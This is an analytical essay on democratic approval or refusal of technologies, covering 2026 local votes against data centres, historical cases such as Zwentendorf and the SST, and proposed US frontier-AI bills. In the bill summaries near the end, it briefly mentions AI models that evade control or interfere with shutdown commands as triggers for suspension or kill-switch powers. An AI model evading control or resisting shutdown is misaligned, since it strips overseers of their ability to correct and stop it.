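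An assembly on AI could bind a government only if a law specified in advance what happens after the assembly votes. The law could make the recommendation take effect unless parliament rejected it by a fixed date, so parliament's usual slowness would favour the assembly. It would also have to specify who chooses the question, because a government that feared the answer could ask about something else. Parliament could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

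### The votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports this count from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) instead gave an early tally of at least 33, and Common Dreams gave 43 out of 44. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's total for the year up to mid-November as 46 out of 47, which includes six places that voted earlier.

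| What voters did on 3 November | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Passed a full ban | 5 |
| Passed a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Passed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Passed another limit, such as zoning rules or a public vote on future projects | 5 |
| Rejected a measure that would have helped data centres | 6 |
| Gave a non-binding opinion against data centres | 9 |
| Rejected new limits (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

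The New Republic's headline is wrong, because no state voted as a whole and places in only five of the ten states passed bans. Four of the six rejections in the table came from Wilmington, Ohio, which voted separately on four pieces of land.

Even so, 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data-centre development, according to Capital B. In Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, a ban won 80% of the vote, although the city had said data centres would bring residents a year without one of their property taxes and 30% off membership of the local YMCA. The state's chamber of commerce and Prologis, a developer building there, funded a campaign against the ban, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). A resident who supported the ban said their side had campaigned with $3,800 (WCPO's *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (2026)). Capital B repeats a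 campaign group's claim that companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1 nationwide. The group has an interest in a large number, but the Trenton figures make a wide gap believable.

These results don't show how the whole country would vote. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so they came mostly from places where opponents had already organised. Courts also kept some other proposals off the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a Missouri judge ruled that residents of Independence could not force a vote on a data centre's tax breaks. The Ohio Supreme Court made Trenton hold its vote but kept one Wilmington proposal off the ballot because a clause letting people sue data centres went beyond the city's powers, according to WYSO's *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

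The industry won a vote on 1 December, when Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre already under construction. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that about 65% of some 1,006 voters said yes. About 350 people voted no, fewer than the 425 signatures that opponents had submitted for each of the two bond measures. The developer had given the local schools $150,000, and a leading opponent thought its spending helped to win people over. The vote was about financing rather than whether to build, so it is weaker evidence of support than the bans are of opposition. Hollis in Maine and Mandan in North Dakota were due to vote later in December.

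### Sunbury's 25-megawatt cap

Amazon had proposed a $2 billion data centre in Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people in central Ohio. Residents put forward an amendment to the city's charter, its local constitution, to ban building any data centre with a combined monthly demand or peak load above 25 megawatts. It passed with 79% of the vote. Hafeez reports in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers* that Amazon said it was "disappointed with the result".

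The cap is a ban that voters can lift only by changing the charter again. Grove City, also in Ohio, chose an approval rule instead. Its charter now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres or more, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. That measure won only 54.6% of the vote, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), although it would let residents accept a project they liked. The two cities' voters may differ, and the Grove City rule also covers large developments unrelated to computing.

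Lawyers expect arguments over the megawatt caps. According to National Law Review (2026), caps of 20 to 25 megawatts allow what the public thinks of as an ordinary data centre and block the giant ones, but critics say the figure has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure. Drafters have tried to close the obvious loopholes. Trenton's 25-megawatt cap counts power from any source, so a developer can't avoid it by installing gas turbines. It also counts the combined power of buildings on neighbouring plots, according to WYSO's *Data centers are on the ballot in Trenton* (2026).

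### What can defeat a local ban

A developer that has gone far enough with a project may have a vested right to finish it under the rules that applied when it started. The doctrine protects people who spend money in reliance on a permit. In Trenton, Prologis is preparing a 250-megawatt site, ten times the new limit. The company says the vote does not affect its project, and the city said before the vote that existing permits would let it continue. Nick Owens, a lawyer whose group Conserve Ohio helped with the campaigns, replies that the site has no servers and no power connection yet. He told WCPO that Ohio courts have not settled when a project of this size gains vested rights (*Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). In Sunbury, Amazon did not plan to start building until 2028, so it probably has a weaker claim than Prologis.

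A city that blocks a project after it has been proposed may end up owing money. The property company Thor Equities sued Urbana, another Ohio city, in June over a moratorium and zoning changes that came after it had proposed a data centre. It has offered the city $50 million to settle and allow the project. If Urbana fights on and loses, it could owe more than $100 million, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Urbana's voters recalled the mayor and passed a ban on data centres above 7.5 megawatts with 77% of the vote, but the city council still has to decide whether to settle or keep fighting.

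The state can also override a city. Ohio's constitution allows city regulations only if they don't conflict with the state's general laws, so the legislature could try to displace Sunbury's cap by setting uniform rules for siting data centres. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing in November 2014, and about six months later the state took away cities' power to pass such bans. Ohio's politics currently make a similar move less likely, since the incoming governor, Amy Acton, supports a conditional statewide moratorium. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 amendment to the state constitution that would set a 25-megawatt cap, which the legislature could not override.

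Even a ban that survives in court may only move the project to another jurisdiction. Trenton had wanted to annex 600 acres from neighbouring townships for a second Amazon site of about 1,000 megawatts. The vote stops Amazon from building it inside the city, but WYSO reports that the company could still build on the same land through the townships. Trenton residents would then live with the noise, but the city would not receive the tax revenue. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and WVXU expects those with permits to go ahead largely as planned. According to National Law Review, limits on new sites make existing ones more valuable, so the bans may enrich companies that built early.

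### Bills, noise and water, or AI

Most of the voters whom reporters interviewed objected to having a data centre nearby rather than to AI itself. WVXU's environment reporter found that people worried first about electricity bills, then about noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. In WVXU's *An Amazon 'science fair' and quashed legislation* (2026), a man who lives near the proposed Amazon site says he would not mind a warehouse that didn't affect the water and power. In WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, Angela Huffman, who campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI in general.

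Concern about AI itself may have added to the majorities, but nobody can tell from the results how much, because voters worried about AI and voters worried about local effects such as noise and water use would mark the ballot the same way. A survey could separate the two groups by asking residents whether they would accept a silent data centre that paid for its own power and water. If most said yes, companies could overcome the opposition by offering such terms, as the industry has begun to do. Its group Infrastructure for America responded to the election with a voluntary pledge to avoid straining local power and water supplies.

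The limits apply to land, water and electricity, not to what the computers do. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a site just within Sunbury's cap could run about 16,700 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier law, in a little under six months. The same cap would forbid a 30-megawatt data centre that only stored photographs.

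## When democracies approved or refused earlier technologies

Voters in Sunbury refused a building but had no power over the technology inside it. Other democratic bodies have faced decisions about a technology itself, with mixed results. American leaders built the atomic bomb without asking the public, and Congress decided who would control it only afterwards. Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner in 1971, and a city council in Massachusetts paused genetic experiments in 1976. Austrians voted in 1978 against a nuclear plant that was ready to run. The British Parliament approved a new form of IVF in 2015.

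### The atomic bomb

President Franklin Roosevelt decided to pursue an atomic bomb in October 1941 and limited policy decisions about it to a group of six men, including himself. He approved $500 million for the project in late December 1942, according to the Department of Energy. At first the War Department paid for it with money Congress had approved for other purposes.

By 1944 that money no longer covered the cost. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went to House leaders with the army's chief of staff and the head of wartime research. He asked them to provide the money and discourage debate about it, then made the same request in the Senate. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who investigated the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew what the $800 million was for. The leaders listed the money under the heading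 "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates of both chambers and found nobody who questioned it.

The historian Barton Bernstein has accused Edmondson of making errors in her newspaper article and presenting long-known facts as discoveries, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024). A War Department memo supports her main point but suggests that more legislators knew something about the project. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) wrote that officials had mentioned it "in a general way" in secret sessions with a House subcommittee. In February 1945 he told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but declined to answer several other questions. Members also heard about it from constituents, since it employed 120,000 people. Many of them therefore knew that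 the army was spending heavily on a secret project, but very few knew what it was.

Some members of Congress tried to find out what the money was for. Stimson had already turned away Harry Truman's Senate committee on wartime waste, and Truman got a full briefing only after he became president. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson thought a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads would satisfy Engel for the time being, and recommended showing him one. Congress had the formal power to refuse the money throughout, but its members could not use it to stop a weapon they had never heard of.

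The secrecy also meant that almost nobody could ask whether the project still made sense. Its leaders had feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were far from building one. Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist who left the project for that reason. The work continued, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

Congress openly debated who should control atomic energy only after Hiroshima. An early bill, drafted with the army's help, would have given the military a large role. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead. The Senate approved his bill on 1 June 1946, the House followed on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Civilian control has largely lasted,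 and a civilian department still builds American nuclear weapons. But The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the act contained no rules on when anyone could use them. It also let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces, which held nearly all of them from the Eisenhower years onwards.

### The supersonic airliner

Boeing was designing the supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner intended to fly at 1,800 miles an hour. The government had invested $864 million in it over seven years, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*. Airlines had ordered 122 of the planes, HistoryLink reports, and foreign rivals, the British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, were already making test flights.

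On 18 March 1971 the House voted 217 to 204 to delete $134 million for the supersonic transport (SST) prototypes, according to LCV's *SST I* (1971). President Nixon then telephoned wavering senators, and Vice President Spiro Agnew stood ready to break a tie, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. The House voted 201 to 195 in May to revive the project, but a week later the Senate removed the funds by 58 to 37 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*).

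By then both the president and the House wanted the SST, but the Senate could end it alone, and did, because government spending works like an approval rule, under which a project ends unless both chambers keep voting to fund it. If private investors had been paying for the SST, its opponents would have needed a law to stop it. The House would have voted against such a law, and Nixon would have vetoed it.

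Congress had a good deal of information, though not all that existed. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Scientists were beginning to ask whether a fleet of SSTs would damage the ozone layer, but had no firm answer. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin had advised the White House to end the project. The White House kept its report secret until after the last vote, although Garwin told Congress his own opinion. Nixon's *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* repeated a promise that production would not start until all environmental concerns had been met, but this did not persuade the Senate.

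Boeing laid off thousands of workers, and the Senate voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). The decision to withhold public money has lasted for more than 50 years. It looks sensible in hindsight, since airlines flew only 14 Concordes and British and French taxpayers never recovered the development costs. But Congress did not forbid anyone to build a supersonic airliner, and private American companies are trying again. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift a 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flights over land.

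### Genetic research in Cambridge

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. The scientists who invented the technique worried that it might create dangerous microbes, and in 1974 some of them called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments. By 1976 they had largely gone back to work, and Harvard planned a special laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research.

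On 7 July 1976, after two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered only experiments that needed one of the two strictest of the four containment levels in new federal guidelines. The council later extended it by three months so that a review board could finish its work.

Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected this because he expected the two camps to fight. He also thought scientists with a personal interest in the experiments should not control them. He appointed local residents instead, including a nun and a director of a family services charity. They spent about four months studying the subject and questioning experts, then recommended that the research be allowed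 under certain conditions.

The ordinance the Cambridge City Council (1977) passed in February required each institution to write a safety manual. It also created a five-member committee to oversee the work and excluded experiments too dangerous for the permitted level of containment. The vote was unanimous. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, even Vellucci supported the ordinance after his own proposed ban failed, although he filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the research.

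The Harvard Crimson reported that the board was praised by both George Wald, a Nobel prizewinner who opposed the experiments, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported them. This is evidence against Brennan's view that ordinary citizens are not competent to judge technical questions. The residents were not experts, but they had months to learn and no stake in the answer. However, the technique turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and federal officials soon relaxed their own rules. If the board had approved something that proved dangerous, it might have a worse reputation today.

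The arrangement lasted because the city kept adapting it. In 1980 the council recalled the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Cambridge still requires permits for this work. The short moratorium and permanent oversight did not drive the industry away, and the city has become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

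### Austria's unused nuclear plant

In 1972, Austria began building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The governing Social Democrats supported it, but the opposition People's Party withdrew its support in 1977 as protests grew, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by hdgö, the country's museum of contemporary history. The government then called a referendum, which it expected to win, on whether a law allowing the plant to open should take effect.

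On 5 November 1978, 1,606,777 Austrians voted no and 1,576,709 voted yes in a referendum on nuclear power, according to Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. The margin was 30,068 votes, or 0.94 percentage points, and another 75,996 people cast invalid ballots. Turnout was 64%, so the no voters made up just under a third of the electorate.

Voters had not had long to think about nuclear power. The Österreichische Mediathek, a sound and video archive, found that radio news covered the Austrian programme only occasionally until 1976, then steadily more often. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also suggested that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives may have voted no to get rid of him. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, disputes that this decided the result, citing a 1980 poll of 1,500 people in which 52.5% still opposed opening the plant. The poll's margin of error was about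 2.5 points, so it suggests real opposition but hardly proves a majority.

Kreisky stayed in office, and in December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. A later parliament could have repealed the ban with an ordinary vote, and the plant's supporters kept trying to reopen the question until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The owners gave up in 1985. Including maintenance and winding up the company, the plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion (Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*). That is roughly €200 per eligible voter. In 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution.

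Austrians split almost evenly when they voted on nuclear power, which gives good grounds to doubt the common claim that opposition to it is part of the Austrian character. Politicians chose to treat the narrow result as final and passed a unanimous ban. Bayer, in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, also questions whether the protest movement produced the consensus against nuclear power. In Finland, by contrast, parliament votes before construction starts, so a refusal costs much less.

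### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child gets nearly all of its genes from its parents and a few from the donor, which a daughter can pass on to her own children.

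British law prohibited mitochondrial donation, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers a power to allow it through regulations that both chambers had to approve. This approval rule gave researchers, officials and the public several years to discuss the technique before anyone could use it on patients. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, published an ethical review in 2012, and the fertility regulator consulted the public. BioNews' *House of Lords gives green light to mitochondrial donation* also mentions three expert reviews of safety and effectiveness.

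Critics of mitochondrial donation warned of "three-parent" designer babies. The UK House of Commons approved regulations allowing the procedure on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015)). Three weeks later, opponents in the House of Lords proposed a motion to block the regulations over safety and legal concerns, and lost by 280 to 48.

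The vote allowed the treatment only under licence. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), had to design the licensing system, and promised in its *Statement on mitochondrial donation* that it would be "rigorous and robust". The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017 and approves each patient's treatment separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle announced that eight babies had been born after the procedure. Parliament has kept the permission in place, but the treatment will have come too late for some women because the preparation took years.

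The United States made the opposite decision with much less discussion. Since December 2015, a clause in Congress's annual spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for this kind of treatment. John Zhang, a New York doctor, moved the nuclear DNA between eggs at his clinic there but transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, and a baby was born in 2016.

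### What the five cases had in common

| Technology and outcome | Public money | Fixed site | Time before use | Available substitutes | Foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, built without a public decision | All of it | Yes, with its purpose secret | Under four years from Roosevelt's decision | Conventional bombing | Germany, as its builders believed |
| Supersonic airliner, refused | Most of it | Boeing's factory | Several years, with no prototype finished | Ordinary jets | Britain and France, Soviet Union |
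| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, paused and then allowed | Federal research grants, which the city did not control | University laboratories | Seven months between the first vote and the ordinance | Lower-risk experiments | Scientists abroad, but little sense of a race |
| Zwentendorf, refused | Mostly from publicly owned utilities | Yes | Plant finished but not running | Hydropower, coal and imports | None that mattered |
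| Mitochondrial donation, approved | Some research funding | Licensed clinics | Seven years from the 2008 power to the vote | Donor eggs or adoption, without a genetic link to the mother | A few clinics abroad |

Five cases cannot show which of these features mattered most, because too many of them differ at once, but they do rule out some simple theories. Public money alone does not give the public control, since taxpayers funded the entire atomic bomb project. A fixed site does not give the public control either. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for the bomb plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), but they did not know what the government wanted the land for. Foreign competition does not always persuade lawmakers, since senators ended the SST while two foreign rivals were flying.

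Both refusals were easier because neither public had to give up something it already used. Americans could still cross the Atlantic by ordinary jet, and Austrians still had electricity. It also helped that no enemy could threaten either country with a faster airliner or a cheaper power station.

### How frontier AI compares

Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop it rather than just decline to fund it. Either chamber or a president's veto could block that law. A government could refuse to buy AI or deny companies cheap land and power, but a developer with enough money could continue without its help.

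Data centres have fixed sites, so local voters could refuse them this year. But a company that loses in one town can train the same model in another. Cambridge had more leverage over Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because they were not going to move. People who live near a data centre also have a milder version of Oak Ridge's problem, since they can see the building but can't tell what is running inside it.

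Frontier AI leaves voters much less time to decide than Zwentendorf did. The Austrian plant could not harm anyone while they decided, but a developer can start using a model internally as soon as it finishes training. Cambridge took seven months to decide on one type of experiment. At the pace OpenAI kept this autumn, it could shelve one model and release the next about four times in seven months. The British approach fits AI better, because Parliament set the default years in advance and researchers had to wait for permission. Copying it would require legislators to forbid a kind of system before anyone knew how to build it.

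Whether frontier AI has good substitutes depends on what a law would forbid. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters could keep using it if Congress banned superintelligence, much as air travellers kept their ordinary jets. A ban on current models would take away a tool people already use. Patients who hope superintelligence will find a cure may have no good substitute, and their claim resembles that of the families who wanted mitochondrial donation.

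AI is closer to the atomic bomb than to the other technologies in the role that foreign rivals play. Many American officials believe that falling behind China would endanger the country, an argument nobody made about foreign rivals in the case of Concorde. The fear of a German bomb shows how such a belief can outlast the evidence for it. A government that justifies AI development by a rival's progress should have to check that progress regularly and report what it finds to at least some elected legislators, including some who did not originally support the project.

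### Whether remembered refusals are typical

People who think societies can stop AI often collect examples of technologies that societies stopped or slowed. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, gave a long list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). One objection is that such lists leave out the failures. Suppose governments tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with ten. If historians wrote about nine of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the recorded cases would be successes, although the true rate was one in ten.

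Governments have failed many times to control new technologies. Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) describes how rulers tried to suppress coffee and how dairy farmers got laws passed against margarine, though both products survived. Many other technologies, such as social media, spread so quickly that no legislature voted on whether to allow them. But some refusals leave no record, because a project that officials quietly decline to fund never becomes famous. Nobody has a complete list of cases, so the real success rate is unknown.

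Zwentendorf and the SST show that democracies sometimes turn down powerful technologies. But these cases come from a biased sample, so they are poor evidence that a democracy would probably succeed if it tried to turn down AI.

Human cloning, which Lazar and Pascal cite as an example of restraint, is weaker evidence than it looks. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only live birth from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Anyone who tried to clone people would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps severely ill children. Few people want a clone anyway, since ordinary IVF helps most infertile couples, and a country gains no military or economic advantage by producing one. The United States has never passed a federal ban. The House approved one in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. Laws in other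 countries may have discouraged some attempts, but nobody can tell how well they would have worked if cloning had been safe, profitable and popular, as many people expect AI to be.

### Whether Austria was right to refuse

A democratic decision can still do harm. Austria built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, close to the unused nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power. Zwentendorf would have produced about 4.9 terawatt-hours a year if its 700 megawatts had run 80% of the time. Replacing all of that with average coal power would cause about 120 deaths a year, or 3,600 over 30 years. If coal replaced only a third and hydropower the rest, the 30-year total would be about 1,200. Dürnrohr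 had better filters than most coal plants, so the real number is probably lower.

Opponents of Zwentendorf worried more about an accident. If the plant had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths over 30 years would be about 30. The chance of an accident would have to be about 40 times higher for expected deaths to match even the lower estimate for coal. Four German reactors of the same type ran for years without a major accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's study of Germany's phase-out also suggests that rejecting nuclear power can cause more deaths than it prevents.

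Expected deaths were only part of what the voters were deciding. A serious accident could have forced the evacuation of Vienna, and the plant would have produced waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Many people reasonably accept somewhat more expected harm to avoid a small chance of losing their capital. Supporters of nuclear power can reply that few voters in 1978 weighed the deaths from coal, because those deaths happen one at a time and countries don't hold referendums on them.

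Based on the figures above, the refusal probably caused more deaths than it prevented, but Austrians could have reversed it. The owners maintained the finished plant until 1985, so parliament had more than six years to repeal the ban and open it. If voters had approved the plant and it had then contaminated Vienna, no later vote could have undone the damage.

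## Laws and agencies that could approve or block AI development

Austrian voters decided about one finished nuclear plant, but a law on frontier AI has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. It must settle in advance who gives permission, at which stage, and what happens if that person or body does nothing. Members of Congress have proposed several answers, but none of their bills has passed, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. Finland and Germany worked out earlier answers for nuclear power.

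### Decisions that Congress keeps for itself

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March as S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a list of safeguards. These safeguards would require that the federal government review and approve AI products before their release and that workers share in the gains from AI. They would also bar new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and let affected communities refuse them.

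Even after passing these safeguards, Congress would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Without this requirement, a company could ask a judge to rule that some existing jobs programme met the conditions, and start building. However, a later Congress could lift the moratorium without passing any of the safeguards, because the list does not bind future legislators.

The bill is an approval rule that blocks construction by default, and the House, the Senate and the president would normally all have to agree to lift the moratorium. But it applies to buildings rather than models, so companies could keep training on the chips they already have. The bill sets no fine for building during the moratorium, although the Energy Department could inspect sites and refuse future permits.

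The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give Congress the final say over which AI systems the law covers. At first it would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Developers of covered systems would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, data and model weights on request. Any developer that released a covered system without taking part would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

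Under S. 2938, a developer that cooperated with the tests could release its model the next day, even if the model had performed very badly. The testing programme is meant to give Congress evidence for a permanent law, which the Energy Secretary would have to recommend within 360 days. The options could include licensing and even nationalisation.

### Why Congress cannot veto a model on its own

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot give either chamber the power to overrule an agency's AI licensing decisions on its own. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials let him remain in the country. In 1975 the House of Representatives voted to overturn their decision, under a law that gave either chamber this power. The Court held that the vote changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which both chambers must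 pass and the president must sign, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 laws with similar provisions.

Congress can still require a joint resolution, which goes to the president like any other bill. If an agency's decision needs a resolution of approval, as with the definition in S. 2938, either chamber can block the decision by doing nothing, and the president can block it with a veto. Under a law that provides for a resolution of disapproval instead, the agency's decision stands unless Congress acts. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel agency rules by a resolution of disapproval, but a president will usually veto a resolution against his own agency. Congress canceled only one rule under the act in its first 20 years, just after a change of president.

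A sunset clause, which makes a law or permission expire on a fixed date, can give one chamber of Congress much of the power it lost in *Chadha*. If a law allowed training runs above a certain size for two years at a time, either chamber could stop them by declining to renew the permission. The sunset clause in S. 2938 would instead end the bill's testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so inaction would end the oversight and let development continue.

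An expiring permission may lapse because Congress is busy or deadlocked, without anyone deciding to stop AI development. A law could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a vote. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress agreed to vote on certain trade agreements within about 90 sitting days and without amendments. Either chamber can change such rules, but it would have to do so openly.

### Finland's vote before construction

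Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 created an approval rule with a vote near the start. A company that wanted to build a reactor needed a "decision-in-principle", which worked as follows:

1. The company applied to the government, and the nuclear safety authority made a preliminary assessment.
2. The council of the host municipality said whether it accepted the plant. If it refused, the government had to reject the application.
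3. The government decided whether the project was in line with the overall good of society.
4. Parliament upheld or overturned a favourable decision, but could not amend it.
5. The company then applied for separate licences to build and to operate the plant.

In September 1993 Finland's parliament rejected a fifth nuclear reactor by 107 votes to 90, overturning the government's approval. In May 2002 it approved one by 107 to 92.

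Finland's 2002 decision took about 18 months from the application. Frontier developers release new models far more often than that, so a legislature that copied Finland would have to vote on a class of systems, such as all training runs above 10^27 operations. It could then leave decisions about individual models to an agency.

S. 4214 would require a local veto like the Finnish municipality's. A town council represents its residents on noise, water and tax revenue, but it can't consent for everyone else a dangerous model might harm. A town that needs the revenue may also accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

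### What a parliament has to decide itself

In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a farmer's challenge to the permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court held that parliament itself must make the essential decisions, particularly those that affect basic rights, and that whether to allow nuclear power was one of them. It upheld the Atomic Energy Act because parliament had made that decision by passing it. The act could let regulators set the technical standards, because a statute could not keep up with advances in reactor safety. The court added that parliament might have to reconsider its original decision if later developments undermined it.

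By this standard, a legislature would have to decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, but an agency could choose the tests and update them. Parliament approved the reactor and the builders finished it in 1985, but the state government refused the last permits it needed to run. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after it had cost about 7 billion marks.

The US Congress can delegate power to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for failing to do this since the 1930s. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. Stopping AI development would probably qualify, so a regulator would have a weak legal case for claiming that power under an old statute written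 for another purpose.

### Decisions left to an agency

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency was "up and running" and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Unlike S. 4214, the bill would not require Congress to vote again to end the pause.

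The president would therefore have much more influence over how long the pause lasted. He could end the pause on advanced AI by hiring a small staff and having them publish lenient rules, whereas ending the moratorium in S. 4214 would require him to persuade both chambers to pass a law. He could also prolong the pause by leaving the agency's posts empty. The Senate would have some control if it had to confirm the agency's head, though presidents often avoid confirmation by appointing acting officials.

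Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is before the House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, uses a veto rule. Companies could train, use and sell frontier models without asking, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend any of these activities if they posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, an attack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Mass unemployment would not count. The power works in stages:

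1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
3. The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

These rules address several complaints about the order against Anthropic in June. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days. No official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state disclosure laws and also stop states from making developers get approval for a model on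 grounds of catastrophic risk.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is narrower and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had already occurred. Such incidents include ten deaths, $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown command and a loss of control. This power could limit the damage from an accident, but it could not be used to prevent the first one.

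| Bill | Who decides | What they can stop | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Congress and the president | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Building stays banned |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department, but only on whether the developer has cooperated | Release by a developer that refuses testing | Cooperative developers can release anything |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress on superintelligence, a new agency on other advanced AI | Development and release | Both stay banned |
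| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Training, internal use and release | All three go ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | Use of a system after an incident | The system keeps running |

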